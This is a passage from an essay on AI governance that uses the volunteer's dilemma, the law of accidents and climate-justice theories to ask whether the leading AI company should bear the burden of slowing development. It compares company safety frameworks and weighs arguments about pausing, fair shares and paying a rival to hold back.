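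There are other reasons to think Anthropic lost little by waiting. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, pointed out that OpenAI had already had to slow down by about the same amount during the autumn. He also believed that Chinese companies were falling behind because American companies had made it harder for them to train on American models' answers. If he is right, Anthropic risked less by waiting because both OpenAI and the Chinese companies had become less of a threat, just as a company risks less by pausing when others pause too.

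Amodei writes that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission, and that doing so gains it influence. Job candidates choose the company for its responsible practices, and its rivals then copy them. He calls this a race to the top and says it works best for the company in front, though he admits that being in front also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company racing to lead on safety also makes its rivals race harder. Since Amodei concedes that a company can set an example from second place, Mowshowitz thinks it could do so without pushing so hard to be first.

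Restraint is just as useful to others when it is self-interested. In the volunteer's dilemma every volunteer acts out of self-interest, and a private benefit from volunteering lowers the cost ratio. But we should expect a company that slows down to reassure investors, satisfy legislators or repair its own security to speed up again once those reasons no longer apply, even if the shared danger is as great as before.

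### What the companies' rules say

The leading companies have written rules for when they would stop, and most of these rules make an exception if rivals do not stop too. Anthropic's policy comes closest to a promise that the leader would hold back alone. Earlier versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed it to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models. Version 3, of February 2026, replaced this with a commitment to delay development if Anthropic both considers itself the leader of the race and thinks the risk of catastrophe is significant (Perrigo, 2026, *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*). Anthropic argues in the policy that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

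OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that the company will halt development of a model that reaches the Critical level until it has worked out adequate safeguards. But if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its requirements. It would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, disclose publicly that it was relaxing the requirements, and judge that doing so would not add much to the overall danger. According to Harrison Dupré, the company was rewriting the framework by August 2026.

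Google DeepMind is more direct about its dependence on others. The February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* says that its measures will protect society only if all the relevant organisations take similar ones, and that whether it adopts them may depend on whether others do. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) requires the company to stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. That condition would not be met if a rival's model already made the same catastrophe possible.

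| Company | When it would hold back | What changes if rivals go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2026) | When it leads and the risk is significant | The promise to delay lapses if it no longer leads |
| OpenAI (2025) | When a model reaches the Critical level without adequate safeguards | It may relax its requirements |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | When a dangerous model lacks approved safeguards | It may not adopt the measures |
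| Meta (2025) | When its model alone would make a catastrophe possible | Its model may no longer be the only one |

The exceptions have a reasonable basis, since one more company stopping removes little of a danger that a rival has already created. But they reverse the logic of the volunteer's dilemma. A player in that game has the most reason to act when nobody else will, whereas a company under these rules has the least reason to hold back when its rivals are racing. The exceptions also give each company some incentive to notice that another has gone first.

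OpenAI's 2018 charter contains the opposite kind of rule, in which the follower holds back. OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" any project that shares its values, cares about safety and comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project succeeds within two years. In the race model, if the second team were certain to keep such a promise, it would never overtake, so the leader could choose complete safety however short its lead.

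The two companies' promises would fit together well, because Anthropic would slow down when it led and OpenAI would not use the opportunity to pass it. But each company decides for itself whether the conditions apply. OpenAI would have to conclude that Anthropic shares its values and is closer to success, and two companies that swap places on an index within weeks can easily disagree about who is behind. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a set of limits for every company. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that OpenAI asked all its rivals to promise that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control of the future.

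### Which equilibrium this resembles

In the strong-volunteer equilibrium, one developer would hold back for as long as the danger lasted, and the others would keep racing while its restraint protected them. Anthropic's delay partly fits this description, because the company at the top of the index acted without a promise from anyone. But a volunteer in the equilibrium provides the whole good, and Anthropic's delay gained everybody only a few days. Anthropic was also not the only volunteer, since OpenAI, the other company near the front, had slowed down twice.

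The record could also fit a mixed equilibrium, in which companies hold back occasionally, at times their rivals can't predict. OpenAI's pauses fit Harsanyi's account, in which private circumstances determine whether a player holds back, since each pause followed a failure inside the company. But one year of decisions by a handful of companies is far too little to estimate probabilities from. Both equilibria also assume that a single company's restraint is enough, which nearly everyone involved denies. The employees' statement, Amodei's second and third steps and OpenAI's shared limits are all based on the belief that one company's restraint achieves too little.

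I would not read any of this as evidence that the strong player shirks, as the mixed equilibrium predicts.

The record looks more like a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt in which everyone is still racing than a volunteer's dilemma, apart from a few cases where restraint required little sacrifice. Martin calls it a prisoner's dilemma, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without assurance that the other won't take advantage. The companies' support for common rules doesn't show which game they are in, because players in both games prefer restraint by all to racing by all. The two games would look different only if one company slowed down substantially and its rivals could verify it. The rivals would then slow down too if the game were a stag hunt, but keep racing if it were a prisoner's dilemma.

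Another possibility is that the companies don't think the danger is great enough to justify a longer pause. Amodei believes it is possible to build AI safely and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. So six weeks may be roughly what the company thinks it needs. According to *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026), it will extend the delay if its safety and security work is not satisfactory by January. An extension of several months, while OpenAI and Google trained larger models, would use up most of Anthropic's lead and be much stronger evidence that a leader is willing to bear the burden alone.

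## Whether the strongest ought to carry the burden

Predicting that the swimmer will jump in doesn't show that the swimmer should. The strong-volunteer equilibrium only describes what self-interested players do, and it would be just as stable if all of them thought it unfair. Likewise, a leading AI company that refuses to show restraint hasn't shown that it had no duty to hold back.

Beliefs about duty can still affect what happens. In Schelling's account, players settle on whichever outcome stands out, and a rescue by the swimmer stands out more if everyone at the lake thinks it is the swimmer's job. But this works only if people believe the duty belongs to one particular person, and the usual reasons for giving someone a burden often favor giving it to different people.

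### Four grounds and three farms

Suppose there is a third farm below the leaking dam, between the other two. Any of the three can mend the dam alone. The upper farm caused the leak by letting its cattle graze on the bank.

| Farm | Cost of repair | Loss in a flood | Cost ratio | Savings | Caused the leak? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | 30 | 100 | 0.30 | 50 | Yes |
| Middle | 50 | 100 | 0.50 | 1,000 | No |
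| Lower | 60 | 300 | 0.20 | 200 | No |

If the aim is to keep the total cost low, the upper farm should do the repair. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that accident law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. The law should therefore tend to hold liable whoever can avoid an accident most cheaply, the "cheapest cost avoider". The upper farm should also do the repair if the duty falls on whoever created the danger. If it falls on whoever can best bear the cost, the middle farm should do it, because the repair would take a twentieth of its savings but more than half of the upper farm's. If it falls on whoever gains most from a sound dam, the lower farm should do it.

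The lower farm is also the strong player, so risk dominance selects a farm that only one of the four grounds supports. In other cases, none of the grounds may support choosing the strong player. If a flood would cost the middle farm 280 instead of 100, and the lower farm were the richest, the middle farm would be the strong player, with a ratio of 0.18. But it would not be the cheapest repairer, the richest farm, the one at fault or the one with the most to lose. The cost ratio measures how readily a player should act for its own sake, and it does not depend on fault or wealth.

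Courts seldom know figures like these. In a 1972 article with Jon Hirschoff, Calabresi suggested a simpler test: who is best placed to compare the cost of an accident with the cost of avoiding it, and to act on the result? An AI developer knows more about its models than any outsider, so this test would often put the burden on the developer. But a rule that looked only at cost would make the poorest farm pay for damage somebody else had done if that farm were nearest the dam. Calabresi accepted that justice limits what the law may do to save money.

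### Who should pay for climate change

Philosophers and diplomats have argued over these grounds most fully in the case of climate change. Shue, in *Global environment and international inequality* (1999), defends three principles:

- Those who have gained an unfair advantage by imposing costs on others should bear extra burdens, at least until they have made up for it.
- Those with the most resources should normally contribute the most to a common effort.
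- Nobody who has too little for a decent life should have to make sacrifices while others have far more than enough.

Rich countries have objected to the first principle on the grounds that nobody in the nineteenth century knew what burning coal would do. Shue replies that this is a reason not to punish the factory owners, for instance by charging them double damages, but not a reason to make other people clean up. Another objection is that today's Europeans did not emit those gases. Shue answers that a child born in Belgium in 1975 has had a far better start than one born in Bangladesh, thanks largely to earlier industry. This is a good answer, but it means the Belgian owes something for having benefited from the pollution rather than for having caused it.

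Shue supports the second principle with a calculation. Three people have incomes of 9,000, 3,000 and 900 dollars, and each must contribute a third. Although all three pay the same rate, only the poorest is left with too little to live on, keeping 600 dollars in a place where it takes 750 to survive.

Each principle has gaps on its own. Caney (2009), in *Climate change and the duties of the advantaged*, argues that polluters should pay, but that this rule can't cover the emissions of people who have since died, climate change with natural causes, or the emissions of people too poor to pay. Caney assigns the remaining burden to the wealthy, and more of it to those who became wealthy unjustly. A rich person who has hardly polluted may object to paying for a problem that others caused, but somebody has to bear this burden, and the alternatives are the poor and the victims.

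Shue's conclusion is persuasive because all three principles imply that the rich industrial states should pay first. But this agreement depended on the facts of the time. China now emits more carbon dioxide each year than any other country, though less per person than the United States, and it has become much richer since 1999. As the facts change, the principles can put the burden on different parties, as they do at the dam.

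The 1992 UN climate convention combines the grounds without ranking them. It says that countries have "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities" and that developed countries should take the lead. At the Rio summit that year, the United States said it accepted a leading role because of its wealth and expertise, but not liability for past damage. Countries could therefore agree on who should lead while disagreeing about why. *Treaty Norms and Climate Change Mitigation* (2009) argues that moral arguments about proposals outside a broad international consensus achieve little in practice, but the convention's history suggests that a consensus can also be too vague to settle much.

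One problem was that the convention sorted countries into fixed lists. Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, Greece and Portugal had emissions targets, while Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and Singapore had none. Another was that the strongest country didn't accept its burden. In 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any agreement that would bind the United States but not developing countries, and the United States never ratified Kyoto. The Pew Center on Global Climate Change (1998) proposed judging countries by their responsibility for emissions, their standard of living and their opportunities to cut emissions. The last criterion is close to Calabresi's test and would have required some action from poorer countries that could cut emissions cheaply.

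The leading AI companies resemble Shue's rich states in some ways. They are building the systems that create the danger, they have far more money than most of the people at risk, and their own executives have warned about the danger, so they can't plead ignorance. The company that would lose the least by stopping may be a small one, but its stopping may do little good. Most of the people who would gain from greater safety don't own or work for an AI company.

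### When the others do nothing

Suppose three people are drowning and three equally good swimmers are on the bank. If each swimmer rescues one person, everybody lives. Two swimmers walk away, and the third brings one person ashore. Must the third swimmer go back in for the others?

Murphy (1993), in *The demands of beneficence*, gives a reason to say no. Murphy argues that a principle of doing good should not demand more of a person because others are doing less. On this view, each of us must do as much good as we can, but only up to the sacrifice we would have to make if everyone did their part. Murphy (2000), in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory*, adds that the problem with utilitarianism is its unfairness to those who comply with it, not how much it demands overall.

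The blog post *Fair Shares and Others' Responsibilities* (2008) replies that the people still in the water shouldn't suffer for other people's failings either, and that they would suffer much more than the swimmer. Finley, in the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*, defends a middle position in which we must do what others leave undone, but only up to the greatest sacrifice a duty of rescue can ever require. If that limit is 50 and a fair share is 10, a person whose companions have left may owe up to 50. This seems more plausible than Murphy's limit when lives are at stake, though the third swimmer still has a real complaint against the two who left.

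Fair shares are harder to apply when the good is all or nothing. If the three farms split the cheapest repair equally, each owes 10. If two refuse, the third farm's 10 pays for a third of a repair, which holds back no water. Under Murphy's rule that farm may leave the dam alone, but doing so would be foolish because a flood would cost it at least 100. In a volunteer's dilemma, every player has a selfish reason to do the whole job if nobody else will. Duty matters more when a player would lose by acting alone, for example when most of the benefit of a pause would go to outsiders.

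Murphy's limit also concerns duties to help, and holding back a dangerous model is not obviously a form of help. A driver may not speed through a village just because everyone else does. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, lists a similar reason among the possible motives for dropping out of the race. A company might refuse to destroy humanity itself even if it expects somebody else to do so. The difficulty is that the villagers mainly want nobody to hit them, and one driver's good conduct doesn't help them if it somehow puts a worse driver on the road.

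Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is close to a fair-share rule in practice. It separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from a longer list of measures that the whole industry should take, which Anthropic doesn't promise to follow alone. If every rival with a comparable model can show that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, Anthropic promises to match their protections and to delay its own models until it has done so. Anthropic's reason for not promising more is that pausing alone could leave the world less safe, not, as Murphy argues, that doing more than one's share would be unfair.

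### Exploitation and looking weak

Diekmann called the strong player exploited when it acts alone. Whether it has a moral complaint depends partly on how the players came to differ. A non-swimmer has done nothing to make the swimmer the obvious rescuer, but a farmer who lends out a digger to escape the repair has made a neighbour the obvious one to do it. It also depends on how well off the weak player is. At the three farms, the middle farm is the weakest player but has five times the savings of the lower farm, which is the strongest. If the middle farm waits for its poorer neighbour to mend the dam, its weakness in the game doesn't excuse it.

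The complaint is stronger when the situation repeats. A swimmer who has to make one rescue is unlucky, but a player who keeps the same advantage for years, like those with fixed roles in the Utrecht experiment, carries the burden every time. But the complaint supports compensating the strong player or sharing the work, not letting the dam fail.

A second objection is that a duty on the strong rewards players for looking weak. Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, describes this problem in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Under the old policy, finding that a model had certain capabilities would have required a pause or slowdown that could badly damage the business. Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked those capabilities or that the safeguards were on track, though he doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions.

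Shue considers a similar objection, that people will work less if the rich must pay more. He replies that people need some incentive but not an unlimited one, and that how much is enough is a question of fact. If leading the AI race is worth 100 to a company and the duty to hold back reduces that value by 30, leading is still worth 70. Shue also doubts that more production is always the right goal. His doubt applies more strongly to AI, because a rule that makes leading slightly less attractive would also make companies race less hard.

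This answers the worry that companies will avoid becoming strong, but strong companies could still hide their strength, leaving everyone else without the information they need to judge the danger. A duty to hold back should therefore depend on facts that are hard to disguise, such as how much computing power a company has used, or on the findings of independent evaluators working inside the company.

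### If the careful leader gives way

AI companies most often object that a careful leader who holds back lets a careless rival take over. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* reports an early version from the writer Scott Alexander, who argued that criticism of AI companies will mostly discourage the friendliest and most careful ones, so the reckless ones will reach advanced AI first. Anthropic adds in its policy that responsible developers who fell behind would lose their ability to do safety research. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no company can slow down alone without help from regulators.

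Amodei argues for building safe AI before authoritarian states can build unsafe AI, but he does not make this argument about rival companies. He denies that this is what he means by a "race to the top."

Williams and Freund, who criticize Anthropic's new policy in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, argue that a pause could still do some good by credibly signaling that the company thought the danger was serious, which might push others to deal with it together. A report that called the risk unacceptable while defending a model's release would not have the same effect. They also think a company that blames a collective problem should press harder for regulation. Even so, they largely accept the policy, because they doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused and would rather it were honest about this.

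Karnofsky replies that nobody would take the signal seriously. He expects a long period in which a company can no longer show that its models are safe but can't yet show that they are dangerous. In May 2025 Anthropic strengthened its safeguards against the misuse of its models for weapons because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky thinks a pause during such a period would look like a false alarm, and that some companies not far behind would treat it as an opportunity. He allows that pausing alone as a warning might be the best option one day, but doesn't want a company to commit to it in advance.

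An example from Carlsmith helps show how much this disagreement matters. Two countries are racing to build superintelligence. The chance of human extinction is 50 per cent if the more careful country wins, 60 per cent if its rival wins, and 10 per cent if neither rushes.

Suppose the careful country stops, and its rival follows with probability p. The risk of extinction is then 10 per cent if the rival follows and 60 per cent if it doesn't, or 60 − 50p per cent on average. On these figures, the average is below 50 per cent, and stopping first reduces the risk, if p is greater than 0.2.

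| Chance that the rival follows | Risk if the careful country stops | Risk if it keeps racing |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 50% |
| 20% | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 35% | 50% |

The threshold would be higher if the careful country also cared who was in charge afterwards, and Carlsmith thinks safety advocates have been too reluctant to admit this downside. It would be lower if the two were about equally careful. If the leader's own chance of causing extinction were 58 per cent, a one-in-25 chance of being followed would be enough. The case for staying ahead therefore depends on how much more careful the leader is, and the leader is a poor judge of that, because every company in a race can believe it is the most careful.

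Outsiders have to rely on a company's record, and dropping a promise makes that harder. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the revision as a matter of trust. Karnofsky answers that the old commitment to pause always had exceptions and that a company should be free to correct a bad policy. Both may be right, but a company loses more by revising its promises if it asks others to trust it with the lead on the grounds that it is careful.

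The objection also applies only to dropping out of the race, which Carlsmith distinguishes from "burning a lead", in which a company slows down but stays in front. We can therefore still ask a careful leader to slow down, as long as it keeps its lead. A lead of only a few months, though, may not give it enough time to make the next system safe.

### Paying the volunteer

The grounds for deciding who should carry a burden conflict mainly when the same player has to both act and pay. The upper farm can mend the dam for 30 no matter who pays, so it could do the work while the three farms divide the cost in one of several ways.

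| Basis for sharing the cost | Upper farm | Middle farm | Lower farm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Savings | 1.2 | 24 | 4.8 |
| Loss avoided | 6 | 6 | 18 |

Payment can also settle who acts. In the earlier pair, volunteering costs the strong player 20 and the weak player 80, and the good is worth 100 to each. The weak player could offer to pay the strong one to volunteer.

| Arrangement | Strong player gets | Weak player gets |
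|---|---|---|
| Both randomise, no payment | 80 | 20 |
| Strong player volunteers for 10 | 90 | 90 |
| Strong player volunteers for 30 | 110 | 70 |
| Strong player volunteers for 40 | 120 | 60 |

Any payment between 0 and 80 leaves both players better off than in the mixed equilibrium. Which payment is fair depends on what they want to share equally. A payment of 10 splits the cost of volunteering, while a payment of 40 splits the gain from agreeing, because each player then gets 40 more than when both randomise.

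A small payment may not change who volunteers. If the strong player gets only 10 for volunteering, it still prefers that the weak player act, because it would then have 100 instead of 90. The mixed equilibrium remains, but the weak player must now volunteer 90 per cent of the time, up from 80. With a payment of 30, the strong player gets 110 by volunteering and at most 100 by abstaining, so it volunteers whatever it expects the other to do. The payment must exceed the strong player's cost of 20 to have this effect.

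The strong player also has to be sure of getting the money. Once the strong player has volunteered, the weak player could save 30 by breaking its promise to pay, so the two would do better to leave the money with somebody they both trust.

When many people benefit, each would like the others to pay. In 2007 Ecuador offered to leave a large oil field under the Yasuní rainforest untouched if other countries contributed 3.6 billion dollars, about half of what the oil was worth. By 2013 it had received about 13 million and gave up the plan. The fund that helps developing countries stop using ozone-damaging chemicals has done much better since 1991. Richer countries contribute to it according to an agreed scale, so each knows it isn't paying alone.

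AI companies that pay a rival to hold back might break competition law. Drug companies have paid competitors to delay cheaper versions of their medicines, and the US Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that such deals can be illegal. Amodei accepts that some useful forms of coordination between AI companies are legally difficult and would need government support.

The other problem is that a company would profit from having created a danger, contrary to Shue's first principle, and new companies might start dangerous projects in the hope that somebody would pay them to stop. Governments could reduce this risk by paying for safety research instead and making it public. As Carlsmith points out, a company that drops out of the race can still do this research, and could even put more of its resources into it. Selling the research would let the company recover some of what it lost by stopping, while a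 newcomer with no research to sell would gain nothing by threatening to build something dangerous.
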